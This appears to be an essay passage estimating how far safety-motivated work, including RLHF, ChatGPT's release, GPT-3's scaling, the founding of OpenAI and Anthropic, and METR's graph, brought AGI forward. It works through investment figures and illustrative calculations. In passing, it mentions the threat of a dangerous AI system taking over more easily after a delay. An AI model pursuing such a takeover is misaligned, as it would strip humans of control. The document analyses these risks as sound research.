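More seriously, both models treat every advance as a percentage gain, so one advance can make up for the lack of another. If an idea is the last one needed for AGI, finding it early brings AGI forward by the full time others would have taken to rediscover it. A 1% chance of that brings the expected arrival forward by 3.7 days for each year of rediscovery time, twice the 1.8 days above. Someone who thinks AGI still needs a few rare insights should therefore worry more about unusual ideas than either formula suggests.

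Finally, neither model includes investment. A more impressive product can attract money for chips and staff unrelated to the original idea, and some of that funding may continue after others have caught up. Conjecture relied on this indirect effect when it defended its argument in the comments.

### The investment that followed ChatGPT

Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks and Christiano's of 1 to 4 weeks both cover the full impact of ChatGPT's release, of which RLHF was only one cause. Habryka attributed at least half of that impact to RLHF, while Christiano attributed much less to it.

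Habryka started from his estimate of total investment in 2023, which was 200 to 500 billion dollars, with about 100 billion in startups and other new organisations and the rest inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought that investment varied by about 50% between years and that half of this variation, or 50 to 125 billion dollars, depended on which products succeeded. His figure of 10 billion for ChatGPT was 8 to 20% of that amount, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had gained 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

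Christiano suspected that this kind of reasoning gives too much credit to each event. One could make similar claims about GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions about its own models and many other causes, and the total would far exceed the actual investment. He later conceded that the total could be smaller because independent causes can push in different directions. In that case the squares of their effects add up, so a hundred causes worth 10 billion dollars each typically change investment by only 100 billion.

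Christiano didn't show how he got from a 2 to 5% increase in investment to AGI arriving one or two weeks earlier, but a rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. If investment grows by 70% a year, an extra 2% puts it about two weeks ahead and an extra 5% puts it nearly five weeks ahead. AGI also depends on things other than investment. If half of the head start carries over to the arrival date, AGI arrives between 1 and 2.4 weeks earlier.

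| Step | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Added investment | 10 billion dollars | Probably accepts this |
| Share of the year's total | 2 to 5% | 2 to 5% |
| Effect if it were average AI money | No separate figure | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Adjustment for money aimed at AGI | 3 to 5 times | None |
| Other effects | Small chance of a much fiercer race | Some further acceleration |
| Whole release | 8 to 16 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |

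Habryka's adjustment for money aimed at AGI multiplies Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five, giving 3 to 10 weeks. This adjustment already accounts for much of the gap.

Habryka based the adjustment on a guess that a dollar spent on AGI research speeds up AGI ten times as much as a dollar spent on applying AI. If all the money ChatGPT attracted went to AGI research, an adjustment factor of three to five implies that 11 to 26% of ordinary AI investment did too. That share is plausible for 2023, when much of the field was still building narrower products. But some of the money ChatGPT attracted surely went to companies that only built chat interfaces for other companies' models, so the factor should probably be lower.

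### How soon the money would have come anyway

Christiano also thought that much of this investment would have come anyway. In his view, ChatGPT had such an effect because language models were already much better than the public realised, and people would have found this out when GPT-4 came out, if not sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, so if he was right, ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by at most that long.

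That is hard to reconcile with his own total of 1 to 4 weeks. In a comment on Conjecture's essay, he called it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring AGI half a year closer. At that rate, making AI look fifteen weeks more advanced would bring AGI more than seven weeks closer, which is nearer to Habryka's range than to that total. The figures are consistent if ChatGPT brought forward only part of the excitement. This is likely, because GPT-4 could do things that ChatGPT could not and would have impressed people in March either way.

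GPT-4 might also have attracted less attention without ChatGPT. OpenAI had mostly sold its earlier language models to developers. ChatGPT was free and open to anyone, and several people in the discussion thought this mattered more than the training method. If OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to developers, the public might have taken longer to notice.

Court records from 2026 include an email from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, feared that his company would fade as IBM had while OpenAI became the next Microsoft (The Next Web, *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'*). The email suggests that Microsoft would have invested more in OpenAI even without ChatGPT. How much more is unclear. Microsoft put about 13 billion dollars into OpenAI through early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion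 Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), but that total includes a large deal announced in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release.

### What investment did through 2026

Investment in AI companies fell in the year after ChatGPT's release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts global corporate investment in AI at $253 billion in 2022, $201 billion in 2023, $253 billion in 2024 and $582 billion in 2025. A drop in acquisitions accounts for three-quarters of the fall in 2023. The figures cover acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding and public share offerings, but not companies' spending on their own data centres, where one would expect Google and Microsoft to have responded to ChatGPT.

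Spending on computing rose much faster. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity the world added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70% a year since GPT-4's release, to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. That growth rate implies that the five companies were spending somewhat over $100 billion a year in early 2023, though not all of it on AI. Adding that to Stanford HAI's figure for 2023 gives roughly $300 billion, so Habryka's guess at the total was about right.

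The growth has continued. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026). By late October 2026, the four companies planned to spend up to $740 billion that year, and SpaceX up to $88 billion more, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

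John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that growth in data-centre spending had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT causing some of that growth, but GPT-4 came out only a few months later, and Nvidia's H100, a much better AI chip, reached customers in large numbers in the same period. Companies would have bought H100s without ChatGPT, though perhaps fewer.

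Ten billion dollars is tiny compared with these sums, but that doesn't show that Habryka's estimate in weeks was too low. If ChatGPT permanently raised investment by 2 to 5%, the effect on the 828 billion dollars planned for 2026 would be 17 to 41 billion. Investment would still be only two to five weeks ahead of where it would have been without ChatGPT, for the reason Shah gave Conjecture.

The estimate would have to rise a lot if the boom would have started much later without ChatGPT. With spending growing 70% a year, a one-year delay would have meant 41% less spending in 2026. If half of that delay carried over to the arrival date, ChatGPT would have brought AGI six months closer. Spending data can't distinguish a one-year delay from a three-month delay, because the observed spending would be the same in both cases. GPT-4 and Microsoft's worries make a short delay more likely. So Christiano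 was right to ask how far the release had moved investment forward, even if his answer of one to four weeks was somewhat low.

### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

Christiano later added a footnote to his defence of RLHF because readers had interpreted the defence so differently. He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 made him one of the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not one of the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

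The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. His rank is also plausible. If each of the hundred people had sped up progress by 0.3%, together they would have accounted for about 30% of it, and the leading few presumably contributed much more than 0.3% each.

An estimate of a few days also fits the ChatGPT estimates if one accepts Christiano's total. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, as Habryka thought, and Christiano deserves a third of the credit for RLHF, then his share of his own total of one to four weeks is one to five days. His share of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks is 9 to 19 days. The one-third is invented, but no reasonable value would raise these figures to many months.

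Christiano acknowledged that this was in some sense a big acceleration for one person, but he did not think it had done much harm, because so little work on reducing the danger from AI took place each week in 2018. That defence depends on the safety field losing weeks like those, and not weeks in which more work takes place.

### Progress held back

Christiano also argued that faster progress later would partly make up for a slowdown now. The slowdown would leave an overhang, meaning capability that existing models or hardware already allow but nobody has yet drawn out. If researchers had avoided RLHF, he argued, people would have kept underestimating language models. Progress would have been slower until they realised their mistake, then faster and more abrupt.

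He estimated that powerful AI arrives half a year sooner for each year an advance comes early. An early advance makes AI look better, which speeds up investment, chip development, the training of new researchers and the building of products. But these all take time, so an advance that comes a year early speeds them up by less than a year. By the same reasoning, he thought that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early, the world might have reached the capabilities of early 2023 in about 2018, five years early.

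Keeping half of a gain's value lies between the results of the two growth models. If a 1% gain is worth 2.6 days when somebody makes it, and others would have made it a year later, it keeps none of its value under exponential growth and 1.8 days, or about 70%, in the faster-than-exponential example.

Christiano also thought that time close to AGI is more useful to safety researchers, because they can study the dangerous systems directly and more people take the problem seriously. If speeding up removes a year now but adds half a year later, and later years are twice as useful, the safety field loses nothing overall. He didn't claim that this is what happens. He thought faster progress had probably been good until about GPT-3 and had probably become harmful by 2023, though less harmful than it looked.

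Shah had a related concern about deliberately slowing AI down. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the delay, so a dangerous AI system that arrived later would have more computing power and better algorithms, and could take over more easily.

Conjecture replied that closing an overhang is the same as discovering new capabilities, so it speeds up the field like any other advance. It gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, had known the trick for years before it spread. Conjecture thought the delay had drastically slowed progress. Christiano thought it had barely affected timelines, because the trick became popular at about the time models became good enough to use it.

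Later events support Christiano on the timing but not on the importance of the idea. Reasoning models such as o1 have made written-out reasoning central to AI. But OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, more than two years after Google researchers had made chain-of-thought prompting widely known. If publicity had been the main obstacle, reasoning models should have followed sooner. They also needed stronger base models and a way to train the reasoning.

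Evidence from AI and other technologies gives less support to the idea that fast progress now means slow progress later. In the comments under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, described the group's unpublished work comparing two explanations of steady technological progress. If progress follows an underlying trend that depends only on the date, a technology should soon return to that trend after a large advance. If progress is a series of random advances, a large one should put the technology permanently ahead. In the group's data, large advances did not seem to slow later progress, which fits the random explanation better. The researcher called the work extremely preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics, and still thought that Christiano was probably right.

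The commenter who had joined OpenAI said that closing an overhang early would clearly be good if someone was almost certain to close it eventually, if it was not the only remaining obstacle to AGI, and if closing it early had no effect on what happened afterwards. The last condition means that the impressive results don't attract more investment and that nobody learns anything from the extra time with better systems. The commenter imagined a button that produces half of the remaining research at once, then stops all research until the date when that half would otherwise have been finished. Pressing it would give people more time with advanced systems without changing the date of AGI.

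ChatGPT met only some of these conditions. Someone was bound to show the public what language models could do, and doing so did not produce AGI. But investors and rival companies responded strongly, so the release that ended people's underestimation of AI also brought in money. We therefore can't use the overhang argument to excuse the speed-up without first subtracting the effect of that investment.

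*In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, an April 2023 reply to Conjecture, argues that holding back every AI advance might leave people unprepared, just as putting out every small forest fire lets fuel build up for a much larger one. Its example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, which made people take fake images seriously while doing little, if anything, to bring AGI closer. This supports choosing advances that teach people a lot and add little general capability. A commenter replied that speeding up first and stopping later would require people to know where the real danger begins and to be able to stop in time, and that neither condition holds.

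Christiano also argued that if companies are spending 1 billion dollars on a training run when AI becomes dangerous, they can quickly spend ten times as much, and capability may jump. If they are already spending 10 billion, another tenfold increase is much harder, so he preferred a world in which training runs had already become expensive. Much of the room for sudden growth in spending has since disappeared. Ten times the capital spending planned for 2026 would be more than 8 trillion dollars, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that four of the five companies in that total already spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Companies that held back now would be less able to catch up later by spending more, though they would still benefit from any improvement in chips and algorithms in the meantime.

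## Safety-motivated researchers who scaled models and founded laboratories

Christiano thought that if safety-minded people had sped up AI, they did so almost entirely by getting the field to pay for larger models sooner. His main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He didn't regard that speedup as a side effect of safety research, because the people who trained GPT-3 expected a big advance in capabilities and deliberately went ahead.

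### Who built GPT-3

GPT-3 depended on two earlier advances that had little to do with safety. In June 2017 eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network design that they tested mainly on translation. A year later Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI built the first GPT by training a transformer to predict the text of thousands of books and then fine-tuning it for particular tasks. Other groups had already pre-trained older kinds of network in a similar way, and Google published BERT, another pre-trained transformer, four months after GPT.

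GPT-2 followed in February 2019. Radford was the lead author, and his five co-authors included Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever. Amodei had co-written a widely read list of practical safety problems in 2016. Sutskever is harder to classify because he argued early for scaling up models and only later helped lead an OpenAI team on controlling superintelligent AI.

Safety-minded people were more central to the next two steps. In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al.) showed that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, and Amodei guided it. In May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al.) presented GPT-3. Its list of contributions credits Kaplan and McCandlish with the initial prediction that a giant model would keep improving, and Amodei with designing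 and leading the research. At least eight of the paper's 31 authors, including these three, soon left to found or join Anthropic.

The GPT-3 paper gives practical reasons for the project. Developers had to collect thousands of examples for each new task, and a model that could learn from a few examples would remove that need. In a conversation Anthropic published in December 2024, its founders gave other reasons. Amodei recalled they had scaled up language models because the existing ones weren't clever enough for RLHF. Another founder said the scaling work had begun in OpenAI's safety team, partly because good forecasts of AI progress would make others take safety seriously.

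The founders were looking back after several years, when they were already selling large models. But the RLHF explanation fits the history, since the 2017 prototype with small networks had disappointed Christiano. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much AI safety research, also helped fund Kaplan's later work on why the laws hold, according to the acknowledgements in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021).

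Christiano was not persuaded that safety research requires building larger models sooner. He thought researchers should do what they can with current models and prepare for the next ones. In his view, work that needs a more capable model can wait until somebody else has built it, and much of that work's apparent value comes from being first to make easy discoveries that would still be available a year later.

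### What the scaling laws added

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues found that when neither data nor training time is the bottleneck, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the network) as

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the size of a model lowers its loss by about 5%. Similar formulas describe the effects of more data and more computing power, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network made little difference.

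Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had published much of this more than two years earlier. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used roughly 50 years of processor time to measure how error falls with more training data. They found a power law in all four areas they tested: translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Better network designs shifted the curve down but did not make it steeper. They concluded that simply scaling up data and models was likely to improve accuracy predictably, and they stressed the need for ever more computing power.

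Before joining OpenAI, Amodei worked at Baidu, where he was the lead author of a speech recognition study that Hestness and colleagues cite. In that study, errors fell along a power law as the training data grew. So one of the safety researchers most responsible for GPT-3 had already seen the pattern in an ordinary capabilities laboratory.

Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT also published a scaling law before OpenAI did. Their September 2019 formula predicts error from model size and data together. Rosenfeld's thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), names the Baidu study as the most relevant earlier work. Three groups found such laws in just over two years, so the rediscovery delay for the basic pattern was close to zero.

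But knowing the pattern was not enough to make anyone build GPT-3. In Baidu's tests of word-based language models, the exponent was only about 0.066, so halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much text. A company could reasonably conclude that it should look for something better than scale.

Kaplan and colleagues worked out how to divide a computing budget and concluded that most of any increase should go into a larger model. With ten times the computing power, the model should be about 5.4 times as large but needs only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of models as large as GPT-3.

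The GPT-3 team also bet that small improvements in prediction would bring new abilities. Without special training for the task, GPT-2 had scored 55 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 81.5 under the same conditions, and 85 when it saw a few examples first. The Baidu study had not shown that a lower loss would improve performance this much.

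OpenAI's advice on model size was partly wrong. In March 2022, DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally fast. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed models several times larger because it was trained on far more text. For two years, companies that followed OpenAI's advice had built models too big for their data. The scaling laws sped up spending on large models, but they also caused the field to waste some of that money.

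### How long others would have taken

Companies other than OpenAI were already building larger language models when GPT-3 appeared. The last five models in the table came after GPT-3's publication, so their developers knew that scaling had worked.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced | After GPT-3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 0.3 billion | October 2018 | No |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | February 2019 | No |
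| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8 billion | September 2019 | No |
| T5 | Google | 11 billion | October 2019 | No |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | February 2020 | No |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | May 2020 | – |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 billion | April 2021 | Yes |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | May 2021 | Yes |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | August 2021 | Yes |
| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | October 2021 | Yes |
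| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 | Yes |

Between BERT and Turing-NLG, the largest model outside OpenAI doubled in size about every three months. If that pace had continued, another developer would have matched GPT-3's 175 billion parameters around November 2020, only six months after GPT-3 was announced.

The trend might not have continued, because each step cost more. GPT-3 used about ten times as much computing power as T5. But outside estimates put the computing cost of its final training run at around $5 million, which Google could easily have afforded. Google was also scaling up in a different way. A month after GPT-3, it published a 600-billion-parameter translation model that used only a small fraction of its parameters for each word. Work on that model must have begun before the GPT-3 paper came out.

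The gap of nearly a year between GPT-3 and PanGu-α overstates how long copying took. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about half a year after GPT-3's publication, but did not announce it until December 2021. That matches what people in the field expected. At an October 2020 workshop summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), participants suggested that developers might have only six to nine months before others reproduced their results.

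None of this shows when another company would have made the same bet without GPT-3 as an example. It also matters whether others at OpenAI would have made it without Amodei's group. Sutskever and Radford would still have been there. The GPT-3 paper's contributions list describes Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling and credits Radford with first showing that language models can learn from a few examples.

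Suppose there was a 50% chance that the rest of OpenAI would have built something like GPT-3 six months later. If not, suppose it was equally likely that another company would have done so after one year or after two. The expected delay is then

0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.25 × 24 = 12 months

These numbers are guesses, like the ones for RLHF. The biggest uncertainty is whether companies such as Google would have made such a large leap without seeing somebody else do it first.

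A year's head start on GPT-3 probably mattered more than a similar head start on RLHF, because scale improved nearly everything that language models did. Under Christiano's rule, AGI comes half a year sooner for each year an advance comes early. That may be too much for GPT-3, because chips would have kept improving if it had been delayed, and a company that started late could have caught up by spending more. If only a tenth of the head start survived, AGI would arrive about five weeks earlier.

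### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety worries also helped create the companies where this work took place. In 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December, they and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity.

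This was a replaceability argument. If somebody was going to build AGI anyway, a more careful company could take the place of a less careful one. OpenAI instead became a second competitor alongside Google, and several of its early researchers, including Sutskever, had come from Google or turned down offers from it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had been warning about AI since the early 2000s and co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted AI development to stop. But Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor, at a time when few investors took AGI seriously.

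In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *The AI people have been right a lot*, one writer saw a good argument that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety community. This is plausible for the transformer and BERT but less so for OpenAI, whose founders gave the danger from AI as a reason for starting it.

Without OpenAI, Sutskever and Radford might have worked on language models elsewhere, but they would probably have had less freedom to scale them up. Removing the first case from the GPT-3 estimate leaves delays of one and two years equally likely, which raises the expected delay to 18 months. By Christiano's rule, OpenAI would then have brought AGI nine months closer. This estimate leaves out the effect of OpenAI's competition on Google, which could have been even larger, and the chance that Musk, Altman or somebody else would have started a similar company a few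 years later for purely commercial reasons.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where they would probably have gone on building large models if they had stayed. Anthropic itself therefore sped up capabilities only through the extra money and people it attracted and the pressure it put on its rivals.

Anthropic at first tried to limit that pressure. It trained a version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Christiano praised this as a model of good behaviour, since Anthropic believed a public demonstration would have helped it raise money. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown the public what such a system could do.

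Since then, Anthropic has drawn in many people who might never have built AI systems elsewhere. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin claims that dozens of its staff work on capabilities because they think it is good for Anthropic to be at the frontier, but wouldn't do this work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin thinks they are mistaken. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses Habryka's claim that Anthropic now employs most of the AI safety talent in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Ngo hadn't checked the claim but thought it plausible that the movement would end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for the company.

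If Samin is right, replaceability does not excuse these people in the usual way, because each of them added a researcher to the field even if someone else would have filled the job. If there are 50 such people among the 5,000 research staff assumed earlier for the leading companies, and the crowding exponent is 0.3, they speed up progress by about 0.3%, or one day a year. If each is worth three ordinary researchers, the speedup is a little over three days a year. This calculation can't include the effect of a rival that makes OpenAI and Google hurry, which is probably larger.

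### Now that others take AGI seriously

In 2026 Nikola Jurkovic, who works on AI safety, urged readers to encourage their smart friends to move into the field. Commenters on Jurkovic's page argued over whether such recruits would speed up AI.

One participant thought Barnes's 2021 argument about foresight had held up well. At the time, safety-minded people did a small share of all capabilities work but a much larger share of the work by people who took AGI seriously, which was why they helped create the leading companies. Most people at those companies now take AGI seriously, so the participant expected a new safety recruit to speed up capabilities much less than one would have in the past.

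A hypothetical example shows how large this change could be. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 researchers in an early field aim at AGI, and 100 of them care about safety. Safety-minded people are 1% of the field but 50% of the group that matters. If 20,000 people later aim at AGI and 2,000 of them care about safety, there are twenty times as many safety-minded people, but their share of the group has fallen to 10%.

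Another participant replied that founding the companies has to count as capabilities work. On that view, safety-minded people did a very significant part of the past decade's capabilities work, and any estimate that leaves out the founding of companies will be far too low. The participant also doubted that the advantage had disappeared, arguing that many researchers now talk about AGI only because it has become respectable, while people who think for themselves still work out what advanced AI will look like and so provide a roadmap for everyone else. As an example, the participant said that Anthropic's staff took recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, more seriously than most researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did, which supposedly helped the company catch up from far behind.

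The example is much weaker now, because outsiders are no longer the only people willing to consider the idea. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it wanted an automated research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028.

The wider point about independent thinkers is more plausible, but not all independent thinkers are safety researchers. Radford's work on generative pre-training, which Google's transformer made practical, was a better guide to the next few years than anything the safety community had written by 2018. Safety-minded people may still be over-represented among those who see the next step early. GPT-3 is good evidence that they were in 2020, but there has been no equally clear example since.

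### METR and its graph

The same participant thought that Barnes was now underestimating how much her own organisation speeds up AI. Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In March 2025 it published a graph of AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with Barnes, puts the time horizon at about an hour, up from 30 minutes seven months earlier.

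*measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who had built one of METR's test tasks, argues that METR's graph helps investors more than the public. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. They used METR's trend to predict when agents would reliably do a day's, a year's and a century's work. Two months earlier, an OpenAI employee had joked that stock markets around the world depended on the graph.

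The essay compares METR's graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company invested enough to keep up with the curve. A commenter objected that METR's graph could not have affected models released before it, and also thought that scaling laws, unlike Moore's law, do not depend on anyone's will. The first objection is right about those earlier models. The second overlooks the decision to spend money on scaling, which the 2020 scaling laws had influenced.

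Kwa, a main author of METR's paper, reported in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. That is a doubling every three and a half months, compared with seven months in the original trend. A self-fulfilling prophecy should have kept progress near the predicted line. The measurements are uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, but companies were plainly not matching their pace to the graph. The graph could still have encouraged them to spend more.

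Kwa also complained that people misread the measure, which is based on a 50% success rate and does not measure how long an AI system can work alone. Sequoia's talk of reliable work went beyond what the measure shows. METR has also published results that should discourage investors, such as a July 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI tools.

Christiano gave the best statement of METR's side in July 2023, when METR was still part of his Alignment Research Center. He argued that sharing information about what language models can do reduces the danger on balance, even if it attracts investment, because people who understand the systems are less likely to be surprised by them. Barnes is wary of helping the companies directly, and in the 2025 interview she argued that safety-focused people should stay out of the leading ones.

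Nobody has identified an investment that happened only because of the graph. If the graph raised AI spending by 1%, which seems high, AGI would come three or four days sooner, by the same calculation as for the investment that followed ChatGPT.

People who leave such organisations can also speed up capabilities. In 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI founded Mechanize, the company that sells simulated workplaces. Chris Leong, who follows the safety community closely, called the company irresponsible for trying directly to automate software engineering. The founders disagree with much of the safety community about how dangerous AI is, so it would be odd to count their company as safety research. But they had developed their ideas at Epoch AI, which many people considered part of that community.

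### Whether deliberate work should count

OpenAI trained GPT-3 deliberately, so it was not a capability externality. Knowing that Amodei once led a team that scaled up language models does not help someone choosing between two interpretability projects estimate their side effects, so GPT-3 should be left out of that estimate.

The estimate should include scaling models and founding laboratories when the decision is whether to expand the safety community. If a funder or recruiter brings a hundred people into the field, some may later found a company or decide that safety requires a larger model, which would add to the side effects of their research. Amodei's explanation also blurs the distinction between safety research and scaling, because if he scaled up models to make RLHF work, the scaling was part of a safety plan.

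| What counts | Main head start | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of safety research (RLHF) | 9.6 months | Half a week to eight weeks |
| Deliberate scaling (GPT-3) | 12 months | Five weeks to six months |
| Deliberate scaling and the founding of OpenAI | 18 months | Eight weeks to nine months |

The first row halves the estimated effect of ChatGPT's release, as Habryka did, for both his range and Christiano's. The rows overlap because ChatGPT needed both RLHF and a large language model, so adding the rows would count some of the same time twice. In each of the last two rows, the lower figure assumes that a tenth of the head start survives, and the higher figure assumes that half does. Even the low figure for GPT-3 is higher than all of Christiano's estimates for ChatGPT's release.

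## Insights about agency and the inner workings of models

RLHF and GPT-3 both had close competitors, so the safety community's head start on each was probably about a year. A researcher who works on the theory of agency may have no competitors, so if that work gave AI developers something useful, they might otherwise have waited decades for it.

### A small chance of a long head start

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in 2022 that unusual research seldom shortens AI timelines, but could shorten them a lot when it does. He thought mainstream research was more likely to have some effect, but that somebody else would probably have had the same idea a few months or years later. He took both risks seriously and advised both kinds of researcher to be careful about publishing.

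Some invented numbers illustrate how the two risks compare. Suppose a mainstream project has a 30% chance of making AI 1% more capable, and others would have made the same gain six months later. In the faster-than-exponential model with a = 0.5, success brings AGI about 22 hours closer, so the project brings it six to seven hours closer in expectation. Now suppose a niche project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a new route that reaches AGI five years earlier than the existing one. Its expected effect is 1.8 days, more than six times as large.

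The niche project is riskier if its chance of success is above about 1 in 6,700. At 1 in 100,000, its expected effect is only 26 minutes. Nobody can reliably tell such small probabilities apart, so people who agree with Soares's reasoning can still disagree about which researchers should worry.

In the 1/(np) model, a niche idea has a long expected wait because n is tiny. But the idea can't save more time than the existing route to AGI still needs. If the existing route would take 20 years and the new one takes 15 years to develop, the new one saves five years. It would arrive too late to matter if the existing route needed only four more years, unless developers could combine it with existing systems. The argument gets weaker as AGI gets closer.

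The lack of harm so far is not very reassuring. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 essay, warns that a few findings have most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without harm should not assume that a major one would be harmless. Even if every niche project had a 1% chance of a large effect on capabilities, there would be a 61% chance that none of fifty projects had one. Ruling out a 1% chance with 95% confidence would take about 300 projects without a large effect.

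### Picturing AGI

The long wait depends on safety researchers looking where others don't. One reason to think they do comes from a commenter in the early 2023 discussion with Christiano, who argued that safety researchers are unusually able to picture AGI and unusually interested in designs beyond ever larger models. The commenter went further than Barnes's 2021 reply about foresight by crediting them with better designs as well as better predictions. The main example was Christiano's own work on human feedback, and the commenter expected interpretability to be the next.

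The commenter also offered research on world models as a possible counterexample. In this approach, an AI system learns to predict its surroundings and then trains in a simulation built from those predictions. People outside the safety community had developed the approach, and it involved more than adding layers to a neural network.

Christiano replied that both groups have plenty of clever ideas but that scale has mattered more. He didn't accept RLHF as an exception because he saw it as a typical case of not being clever, where you add layers and optimise the thing you care about.

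He overstated the contrast between cleverness and scale, because some clever ideas made scaling possible. In the discussion under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one researcher argued that scale makes nearly all hand-designed structure in neural networks obsolete. The few exceptions he listed included attention, which lets a model draw on any earlier word, and residual connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged. Large transformers depend on both. But attention came from academic work on translation, and residual connections came from an image recognition team at Microsoft, so neither supports the commenter's claim about safety researchers.

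A better example for the commenter is a prize that MIRI announced in November 2021, almost three years before o1. It offered more than a million dollars for stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, which developers could use to train language models to show their reasoning. But in the same month, researchers at Google and elsewhere showed that language models do better at arithmetic when they write down intermediate steps, and Google's paper on chain-of-thought prompting followed in January 2022. MIRI saw something important early, but others saw it at about the same time, so there was almost no rediscovery delay.

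The commenter was not very worried about safety researchers who quietly pursue their own ideas. He or she thought more harm would come from those who try to win prestige at leading companies by making their ideas work, or who urge the whole field to try more varied approaches. That fits the history of RLHF, which had little commercial effect until a well-funded team applied it to large language models.

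### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

MIRI decided to keep most new results inside the organisation because of the danger that a rare, important insight could pose. Soares announced this change in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018). Staff would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

The policy accompanied a new research programme. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce the network's errors. This produces systems that work but that nobody fully understands. MIRI wanted an equally general method that would produce understandable systems from the start. Soares did not expect it to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or cost, or to handle tasks such as image classification any time soon.

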